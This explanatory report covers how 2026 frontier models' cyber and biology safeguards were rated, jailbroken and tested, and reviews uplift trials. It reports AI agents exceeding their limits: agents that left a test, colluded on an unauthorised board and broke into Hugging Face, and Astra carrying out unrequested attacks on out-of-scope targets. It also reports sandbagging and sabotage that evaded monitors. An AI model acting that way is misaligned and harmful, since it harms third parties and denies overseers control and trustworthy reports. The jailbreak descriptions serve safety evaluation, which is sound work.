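The dispute showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In the early draft that Anthropic published in July 2026, a jailbreak is scored on four criteria, and the total determines its level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

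The criteria can be applied to the Amazon report roughly as follows.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and at the top speeds up even experts | Zero, if Anthropic's retests are right |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Probably low: several simple flaws, one exploit demonstration |
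| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill | Uncertain: the bypass was easy, but a demonstration is not an attack |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | High, certainly once the press had described it |

Under the draft rules, scoring stops if capability gain is zero, and the finding is rated CJS-0 however easy it is to repeat. The result therefore depends on the criterion for which Anthropic supplied the evidence. A reviewer who distrusted the retests and scored the gain even slightly above zero would have to add the other scores, including the high one for discoverability. The reviewer could also raise the final level for reasons the criteria don't cover, such as a single very dangerous output, but could not lower it.

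Anthropic had an interest in a scale that rates its own incident at zero. Techzine makes a broader point, describing the company as bidding to write rules for the entire industry. Still, putting capability gain first seems sound, because a technique that gives attackers only what they already have doesn't make them more dangerous.

A jailbreak's capability gain depends on when it is assessed. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same output would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

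For this reason the score is an imperfect measure of how much a jailbreak reveals about a model. If a competitor released an equally capable model with no safeguards, a jailbreak that exposed everything Fable hides would score zero because it would give attackers nothing new, even though the public would learn a great deal about Fable from it.

A later version comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, version 1.0 of the Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework keeps four similar criteria and grades each from zero to three. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. The baseline still moves as other tools improve.

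A jailbreak gets the top grade for capability gain if the jailbroken model can attack about as well as one running without safeguards, which is close to a definition of complete unmasking. A zero means that ordinary platform policies and security ratings should handle the problem, not that it is harmless. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Tom's Hardware finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped to write it.

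### The safety margin

Anthropic says the Amazon researchers had reached only Fable's safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose.

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. Prohibited uses include ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems. High-risk dual use covers work that security professionals do but that closely resembles an attack, such as building exploits or testing a network by breaking into it. Low-risk dual use includes finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Benign use covers debugging, analysing logs and similar work. Fable's classifiers are meant to block the first two groups completely. They also block much of the low-risk group and, by mistake, some benign requests.

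The margin exists because classifiers make mistakes. If Anthropic set the boundary where danger begins, every missed request near the boundary would be dangerous. Setting it much earlier makes it more likely that a missed request is harmless. Anthropic made Fable's margin much larger than in any previous launch, knowing that this would frustrate people with legitimate requests.

A breach of the margin can look alarming because the model really did answer a cyber request it was supposed to block. A serious breach might begin the same way, and the tester can't see how far the answered request is from the dangerous ones the margin guards against. A wider margin also creates more opportunities for harmless breaches, because the model has to block more harmless requests. A cautious developer could therefore receive more jailbreak reports than a careless one, even if its model is harder to misuse.

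Some of what is in the Amazon report may not belong in the margin. Finding simple flaws fits the low-risk group well, but exploit development is on Anthropic's high-risk list, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Code that only proves a flaw is real may fall short of a usable exploit, and in this case much weaker models could apparently write it. The demonstration is therefore unlikely to be dangerous, but Anthropic's own rules don't clearly permit it, and the company calls the behaviour "a borderline case".

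To get Fable back online, Anthropic trained a classifier to block behaviour that the company still describes as routine defensive work, which hid more of the model's capabilities from ordinary users. A programmer who compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 on such a task in July might have concluded that Fable was the weaker model. Anthropic relaxed some of this blocking in September with Fable 5.1.

### How the safeguards held up in tests

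A breach of the margin would be more worrying if it usually led to answers to the dangerous requests behind it. Before the launch, Anthropic and outside testers had looked for ways through the safeguards using a set of realistic attack tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete these tasks, so if Fable 5 failed one, the cause would probably be the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. For the same reason, a success would show a hole in the safeguards but no ability beyond that of older models.

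AISI made the most progress against Fable 5 itself. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about attacks, including how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. These were interim results from a short test, and AISI was still working on the attack when Fable launched. AISI warns against comparing Fable's safeguards with those of other models by how long the jailbreak took, because the testers had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test.

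Judging by the published descriptions, AISI's result seems more serious than Amazon's. Anthropic included AISI's result in the system card on launch day, and could still say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, a contest that pays people for finding weaknesses, with the security company Gray Swan. The public part drew about 100,000 attempts and produced no universal jailbreak. Two attempts succeeded on individual tasks, both among the simpler and more dual-use ones. However, contestants in this part attacked Opus 4.8, whose safeguards used the same classifier as Fable's but a probe trained for a different model. A private contest on Fable received only 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

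The public contest was less exhaustive than the number of attempts suggests. Anthropic estimates the total effort at around 1,000 hours, which is roughly half a minute per attempt. Contestants had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks heavily, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A determined attacker might not face either restriction.

Anthropic's automated tester, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, can spend up to 400 turns on a task and backtrack when a safeguard blocks it. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their normal safeguards. Fable 5's underlying model is the most capable of the three, so its low score reflects stronger safeguards rather than weaker hacking skills.

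The 5% figure may make Fable's safeguards look stronger than they are. The classifiers' training data included attacks from Anthropic's automated testers, so the safeguards may have been prepared for this kind of attacker. The comparison also shows only that Fable improved on Anthropic's earlier models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, points out that developers usually measure their safeguards against their own earlier models, which makes it hard to compare safeguards across companies.

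Smaller exercises produced mixed results. The testing company ALICE completed none of its assigned tasks, but it found that the safeguards blocked marginal dual-use requests inconsistently, the area where Amazon later found its bypass. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task without success. Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards to exploit a Firefox vulnerability, though it needed five days to adapt an earlier method to the launch version. Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, so this result is close to the limit it had set.

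The Trajectory result matters more for hidden capability than the bug bounty does. The safeguards seem to hide the most capability in exploiting Firefox, but the testers used Opus 4.8, which is weaker than Fable, so they saw only that model's skill. If the method also worked on Fable, it could expose an ability that weaker models lack, but it is uncertain whether it would work because the probe is different.

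FAR.AI later tested Fable 5 and three other models independently. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that it ran 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented techniques, against each model. The attacks covered cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

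FAR.AI calls its standard a floor because it covers only attacks that are already public. GPT-5.6 Sol did just as well as Fable on this test, yet AI Frontiers reports a jailbreak that got cyberattack assistance from Sol.

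## GPT-6 Astra: the public product, vetted access and tests with the filters off

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, on 3 September 2026. It is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in the Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. As with Fable 5, most customers get a model that can do far more than it will do for them. Unlike the Fable case, the tests around Astra also showed that some of OpenAI's models, with the usual filters off, attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

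### How Astra came to be rated Critical

A model reaches the Critical level if it can find zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in many well-defended real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Sol had reached High, the level below.

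On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra's early results were too strong to rule out that the model met the Critical threshold. It delayed parts of Astra's development. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold.

Astra's most striking score, 100% on ExploitBench, is also the weakest evidence. The benchmark tests whether a model can build exploits for known Chrome vulnerabilities, and Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and exploited that. OpenAI also combines five attempts at each vulnerability and gives full marks if any of them ends with the model running arbitrary code, so the 100% isn't comparable with Mythos 5's average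 of 10.75 flags out of 16.

To avoid the training problem, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran arbitrary code much more often than Sol, and it found and used two zero-days in the process.

The tests closest to the definition of Critical were two long attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas. In the first test, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's sandbox. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, and adapting the attack to that release took another 12 hours. In the second test, on an operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control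 within 12 hours.

The security lab Irregular tested Astra separately. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, while Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The rating therefore depends partly on what counts as hardened and how many systems count as "many". A stricter reader might have left Astra at High, though the improvement over Sol is clear on either reading.

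### What paying customers get

Users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan can't use Astra, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The model's capabilities are hidden from them by lack of access rather than by refusals or filters.

Other paying customers can use Astra to review code for security problems, but it refuses more advanced requests such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. Such an exploit is code that shows a flaw is real. Defenders use it to decide which flaws to fix first, and attackers can use it as a starting point for an attack.

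OpenAI measured how much the default safeguards hide by giving Astra the same kinds of task with those safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, the more permissive version for vetted defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of the proof-of-concept tasks by default and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Its completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9% on red-teaming tasks, which involve attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

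Sol completed 5% of the proof-of-concept tasks by default and 90% with Daybreak Blue. A customer who switched from Sol to Astra and kept asking for exploits would therefore have found the new model slightly less useful. With Daybreak Blue, the two models' completion rates are almost equal, even though Astra solved more than twice as many of Irregular's challenges. These rates seem to reflect mainly whether each version will agree to tasks that both models can do, so they are a poor measure of how much more capable Astra is than Sol.

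### What happens to a flagged request

OpenAI filters in two stages, much as Anthropic does. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology. If it does, a second model checks the response against OpenAI's policy and blocks it if it is too risky. For higher-risk uses, another set of classifiers reads patterns inside Astra while it writes. When they detect possible harm, the text stops appearing on the user's screen while a separate check clears or blocks it.

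OpenAI thus describes blocking flagged answers, whereas Anthropic's apps pass flagged requests to a weaker model. OpenAI itself previously rerouted suspicious traffic, in the GPT-5.3-Codex period. According to an OpenAI help page written for GPT-5.6, users may see a message that their request needs extra safety checks, with an offer to retry on a faster model that "may be less capable". If Astra users get the same message, they can at least tell which model they are judging, because they chose it. Another message reads "This content can't be shown".

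Users don't learn about every restriction from these notices. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary for accounts it considers higher risk. This boundary rules out most of the dual-use work that Astra normally accepts. A refusal under the stricter boundary presumably looks like any other, so two subscribers could send the same question, get different answers and form different views of what Astra can do. OpenAI may also temporarily limit API access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity.

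### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

Trusted Access for Cyber is OpenAI's programme for vetted security professionals. It began with identity checks for people whose work OpenAI expected GPT-5.3-Codex's filters to disrupt (*Trusted access for cyber*). OpenAI now also calls the programme Daybreak access, and split it into two tiers in August 2026.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. Blue gives them OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. For Sol, that meant removing the external cyber filters. The model keeps its refusal training and still declines many requests. On a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together, Sol completed 1.5% by default and 2.0% with Blue. Astra completed 3.5% with Blue.

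Daybreak Red gives penetration testers, and others whose authorised work looks like an attack, models that OpenAI has trained further for cybersecurity. One of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is built on Sol and completed 95.0% of the same advanced requests. The extra training added some skill, so the gap between 2.0% and 95.0% doesn't only measure what Sol's refusals hide. Much of the gap is probably due to greater willingness to comply, though, since Sol with Daybreak Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench at its standard length.

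Applicants to either tier must verify their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about how they will use the model. Individual members have had to use a hardware security key since 1 September. Even so, the first Daybreak organisations to receive Astra got it with the full public safeguards. OpenAI initially reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Blue later.

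On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model trained for vulnerability research, to selected Red customers. OpenAI says the model beats Astra on most cyber tasks, but Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). If Irregular is right, vetted defenders using Astra through Blue already have most of GPT-6 Cyber's skill, and Red mainly adds permission to use that skill. OpenAI was also opening Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers.

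GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, it was released to paying users of ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's programming tool Codex, and through the API. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again covers tests for the Critical cyber level and has a section on safeguards. OpenAI had been adding customers to both Daybreak tiers less than two weeks earlier, so it probably kept both tiers. Paying users also received the first Astra in September, without its exploit-writing ability, so the wide release of GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show whether the public version still refuses the same requests.

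### Attacks that nobody requested

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures whether they can turn known flaws into working exploits. Some of the agents left the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Gulf News reports that two of the models being tested were involved, neither of which was Astra.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

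Based on testing it did after the break-in, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. This implies that those safeguards weren't in place during the original test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names the break-in and Astra's early cyber results as the two developments that made stronger controls on training urgent.

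AISI saw related behaviour in its own work. In 122 runs in July 2026, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One run can contain several such actions, so fewer than 19 runs may have included one.

For its September results, AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a fully simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or a supplier they depend on. Nobody had requested the attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

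OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. In one, OpenAI surrounded the hardest ExploitGym tasks with honeypots, systems left easy to break into as bait, to see whether a model would attack the honeypots instead of doing its work. It ran this test without the production cyber safeguards. In another test, it left a message board where a model could find other apparent agents.

| What the model did without being asked | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
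|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tried to attack a honeypot | 59.6% | 0% |
| OpenAI: tried to contact apparent agents on the board | 84% | 27% |
| OpenAI: took the unauthorised action being tested for | 52% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an attack on out-of-scope targets | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The message-board percentages cover only the runs in which the model discovered the board, which both models nearly always did.

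### Ability and behaviour

The two sets of results can both be right, because OpenAI's honeypot figure measures attempts and AISI's measures completed attacks. The rate of completed attacks is the share of runs in which the model tries, multiplied by the share of those attempts that succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol tried in 60% of runs and succeeded about one time in ten, while Astra tried in 30% and almost always succeeded. The completion rates would be close to AISI's, and Astra would try half as often as Sol but complete an attack between four and five times as often. The 29.2% alone can't show whether this happened, because Astra may instead have been more willing to attack in AISI's scenario than in OpenAI's.

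OpenAI's findings of zero failures may not hold outside its tests, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

The proof-of-concept results show ability, because OpenAI asked for the exploits and checked whether Astra produced them. The two laboratory attacks on the browser and the operating system also show ability. The honeypot result shows behaviour, because it records what the model chose to attempt. AISI's September figure reflects both ability and behaviour, as does the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents left their task and had the skill to get into a real company's systems.

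OpenAI also found that Astra can deliberately do badly on a test without the company's monitors noticing, and can sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that these results come largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade the monitors. They show that Astra can hide what it is doing, but not that it tends to.

Safeguards hide ability and behaviour in different ways. When Astra refuses a subscriber's request for an exploit, the subscriber can't see whether it could have written one. A filter that checks requests won't catch a harmless one, even if the model later attacks another system to complete it. OpenAI's filters also check Astra's output, so they might have interrupted some of the attacks that AISI saw. Customers therefore shouldn't expect the 29.2% rate.

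For Astra, OpenAI added a separate monitor that checks whether the model is exceeding its instructions. It reads the model's reasoning and actions during tasks that use tools, and can pause or end the work. ChatGPT or Codex may then ask the user to review the action, while a task on the API stops. The monitor runs alongside the task, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor interrupts it, and on some API requests the monitor can only send an alert. A paused task may be an ordinary user's only sign that the model has exceeded its instructions, but it is a weak sign because OpenAI expects the monitor to stop legitimate work as well.

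### How many defenders should have access

OpenAI wants many vetted defenders to have its strongest cyber tools. It argues that attackers will soon use AI at great speed and scale, and that defenders have little time to prepare. A model that refuses legitimate work wastes some of that time. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the company is offering defenders $1 billion in credits. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes partner companies that use the models for organisations without their own AI security teams.

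Anthropic first gave a smaller group access to Claude Mythos Preview because it feared large-scale cyberattacks. According to a blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), Anthropic began in April with about a dozen founding partners, then added some 40 organisations, and by June had reached 150 in more than 15 countries. A company that approves organisations one at a time can favour those whose software protects the most people, and it has fewer accounts to monitor.

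OpenAI supports part of Anthropic's reasoning by listing stolen accounts and use outside the approved scope as risks among vetted users. Both become more likely as the number of users grows. The Hugging Face incident adds a risk that vetting doesn't address, because a model can go beyond a legitimate task given by an honest defender. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber with this risk in mind. In OpenAI's honeypot test, when given no instructions about staying in scope, the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

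Limiting access to a small group also has drawbacks. Other organisations have to defend themselves with weaker tools, and according to the blog post, a group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview anyway. The two companies' policies have since become more similar. Riley reports that after opening Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic rebuilt its verification programme in October around three access tiers.

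## Biology trials: what models offer once refusals are removed

A computer can check whether an exploit works, so the cyber tests of Mythos 5 and Astra measured attacks directly. Biology has no safe equivalent, because fully testing a model's advice would mean building a weapon, and a person would have to do the laboratory work. Developers therefore measure uplift, which is how much a model improves people's performance on a task.

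Evaluators often test a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing, so that they don't mistake a refusal for missing knowledge. The results still apply if someone finds a jailbreak or steals the weights. Even a helpful-only model may not show its full capabilities, since Anthropic saw its own consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use tasks.

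### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with a chosen level of skill and, ideally, assign them at random to two groups. One group gets the model, usually with internet access, while the control group gets only the internet. Both groups have the same amount of time to do the same task, which may be a written plan, a set of difficult questions or laboratory work with harmless materials. Graders who don't know which group produced a piece of work score it against a rubric listing what a good answer must contain. The uplift is the difference or ratio between the two groups' results.

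Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan, using either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3. Participants could use only their assigned model, so the trial doesn't show what they would have managed with a search engine. Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial can't establish this, because Reflection also reports that the sample was small, that one result was a significant outlier and that the results were not statistically significant.

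Even a good trial with an internet control measures only how much help the model can give, which is the most that refusals could be hiding. To measure how much they actually hide, researchers would need a third group using the public version. Anthropic seems to have run such a trial in 2024. A table of past studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists it as a three-group trial with 30 experts, using both the standard and the helpful-only version of Claude 3. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The trial found no significant uplift, so Claude 3's refusals probably hid little from those experts. The same table gives uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025.

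### The Mythos 5 studies

Anthropic ran four kinds of exercise with people for Mythos 5, three of which generally used an early helpful-only version of the model. The company didn't directly compare that version with the finished model, but expects their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

| Exercise | Participants | Version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panels | Biology and chemistry experts from inside and outside the company | Helpful-only | The experts' own judgement |
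| Biology trial | Five teams of three | Helpful-only | No control group described |
| Chemistry trial | Ten chemists with PhDs | Helpful-only | Seven with the model, three with the internet only |
| Crop-disease exercise | Six teams of two | Final Mythos 5 | Specialists and generalists, all with the model |

The biology panels thought the model made expert research faster and broader. Two experts rated it at least as good as a knowledgeable specialist. An outside panel from the consulting firm Deloitte found it more capable overall than Mythos Preview, and better at criticising its own work. The chemistry experts rated its help at or near specialist level, occasionally close to that of a world-leading expert, but only in a few areas.

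The biology experts also used the model to write attack scenarios, then rated those scenarios largely feasible. Their ratings are weak evidence because experts who steer a model towards a good plan may credit it with their own ideas, and people tend to miss flaws in plans they helped write.

In the biology trial, each team had a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational experience and someone skilled at using language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift from the model on most steps. They were apparently estimating how they would have done without it, since Anthropic describes no comparison team. External experts also graded the work, and every team's plan had critical gaps when stress-tested.

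The chemistry trial did have a control group, and the chemists with the model did better than those with only the internet, though their uplift was mostly moderate. But the control group had only three people, so one unusually weak chemist could account for much of the difference, and Anthropic gives no scores for either group. Anthropic calls the participants non-experts, presumably because they don't specialise in weapons, but they all had doctorates, so the trial can't show how much the model would help an ordinary user.

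### Two days against a crop disease

In the exercise that most concerned Anthropic, six biologists with PhDs, each paired with a language model expert, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, including two world-leading experts on that disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The experts estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI, with an average of 72.5. Anthropic takes the ranking as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

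The result is striking, but it comes from only six teams. If the ranking had been random, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. The two measures agree, which makes chance a little less likely as an explanation, but graders who find a plan scientifically strong will often find it feasible too. The outcome may also have depended on the skill of the language model experts, since a generalist with a very skilled partner could beat a specialist with a mediocre one.

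Because every team had the model, the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The 72.5 days is also a guess about work nobody did. But even if the graders were wrong by a factor of five, the model would have saved a lot of time, so the speed-up is probably better evidence than the ranking.

Refusal training didn't interfere here, because the task was harmless and the teams used the finished model. The biology classifier is therefore the main safeguard hiding this ability from Fable 5's users, and it would probably send a plant scientist's questions to Opus 4.8.

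### What the testers complained about

The testers also listed many weaknesses. The model's first plans were too optimistic, and reviewers repeatedly had to make it revise or retract them. It chose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and it underestimated how small failures add up over a long project. It often noticed a flaw in a request and carried out the request anyway. It recovered poorly when reviewers pointed out its errors.

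The model also invented citations and data, made arithmetic mistakes and gave different estimates of the same quantity in different sessions. The chemistry testers found that it stated figures with the same confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or made them up. The only way to tell was to work them out independently.

Anthropic reports that the model was more useful in chemistry to people with more expertise, and that its biology protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them. Beginners usually can't make those refinements. The company expects that better prompting and supporting software could reduce the model's invented citations and its tendency to lose track of constraints in long sessions.

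### The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Anthropic uses these results to decide whether a model has crossed either of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and then use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

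Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 as a precaution, but says it is hard to be fully confident either way. The company would apply this classification by default unless it had compelling evidence that the model fell short. None of the human exercises tested people with only an undergraduate degree working alone, so they give little direct evidence about the group that CB-1 describes.

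Anthropic also relied on automated tests. Mythos 5 scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which xAI also used for Grok, compared with 22.1% for human experts. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two longer planning tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. The 0.77 was slightly lower than Mythos Preview's score. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps that earn points under the rubric, not to the newer model knowing less.

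Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The main evidence that it had crossed the threshold was the crop-disease exercise, the experts' praise and a strong result in predicting the properties of harmless viral sequences. The main evidence against was that the model rarely had original ideas and showed poor strategic judgement. Nobody had tested its weapons-related designs in a laboratory, so the company couldn't tell whether they would work.

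Although Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, Anthropic thinks that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers and materially improve their chances of success. It adds that the model may already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. Because a threshold reduces a gradual increase in capability to a yes or no, a reader who saw only the "no" would miss most of what the company says about the risk.

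### Novices in a real laboratory

A model can know a lot about biology without helping a beginner do lab work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

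The participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, without human guidance or written protocols. All five tasks used harmless materials, and three of them formed a core sequence that models part of a virology workflow. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Only four people with models (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be chance. But people with models got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

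Hong and colleagues chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people finished. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in this setting, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

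The safety classifiers were off, but Hong and colleagues don't report removing refusal training, so the models were probably not helpful-only. Refusals are still unlikely to explain the result, since the work was harmless and participants did get step-by-step instructions for some tasks. On one task, participants struggled because the models frequently gave them wrong answers. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do the work by hand.

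The models in the trial looked very capable from their test scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that the leading model at the time of the trial scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about twice as high as virologists working in their own fields. The trial is a good reason not to treat such a score as a measure of what a beginner could achieve.

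The trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are considerably stronger. Participants might also have got more out of the same models with better training. They had only a four-hour introduction, and 40% never uploaded an image to the model. But participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

### Novices at a computer

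Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. The team, mainly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices computer-based biology tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for some tasks. They worked with either the internet alone or the internet and several language models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

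Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. The reported figure of 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) appears to be an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had at most 30 minutes per question while the novices had up to 90.

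Only ten people, none with a science background, answered the large number of questions in six of the eight benchmarks, switching between the two conditions. On the longest task, people with access to models did no better than those without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because everyone received the key research paper at the start. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may have come from models finding and explaining published work.

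The two novice studies don't really conflict, because it is easier to have a model answer a question about laboratory work than to have it do the work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical execution.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards barely hindered the novices. Their abstract says that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information. The study measured something weaker. Participants wrote notes after each task, and a language model checked the notes for signs of trouble with safeguards. It found none for 89.6% of the participants who had models. But the suggested questions for the notes didn't mention safeguards, so a participant who was refused and then rephrased the request might not have mentioned the refusal.

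The coding also looks unreliable. It recorded a refusal by a language model for 24.7% of the participants who had models, and for 22.1% of the control group, who had no model to refuse them. Either the label covers more than its name suggests or the coding contains many mistakes. The safest reading is that the safeguards didn't stop novices from improving a great deal on these questions, which came from benchmarks and were probably less alarming than an open request for a weapon.

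Refusals lowered one set of scores. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models without human help on the longest task, two refused most or all of the prompts. The researchers counted each refusal as zero, so the models' average partly reflects how often they refused.

### How much help is hidden, and from whom

No published trial of Mythos 5 gave one group the helpful-only model and another the public product, so nobody knows exactly how much dangerous help the refusals hide. As with the Firefox exploits, the amount also depends on whether Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 scored 47% on the Virology Capabilities Test, nine percentage points below Mythos 5, so a user who gets its answer to a similar question may lose fairly little.

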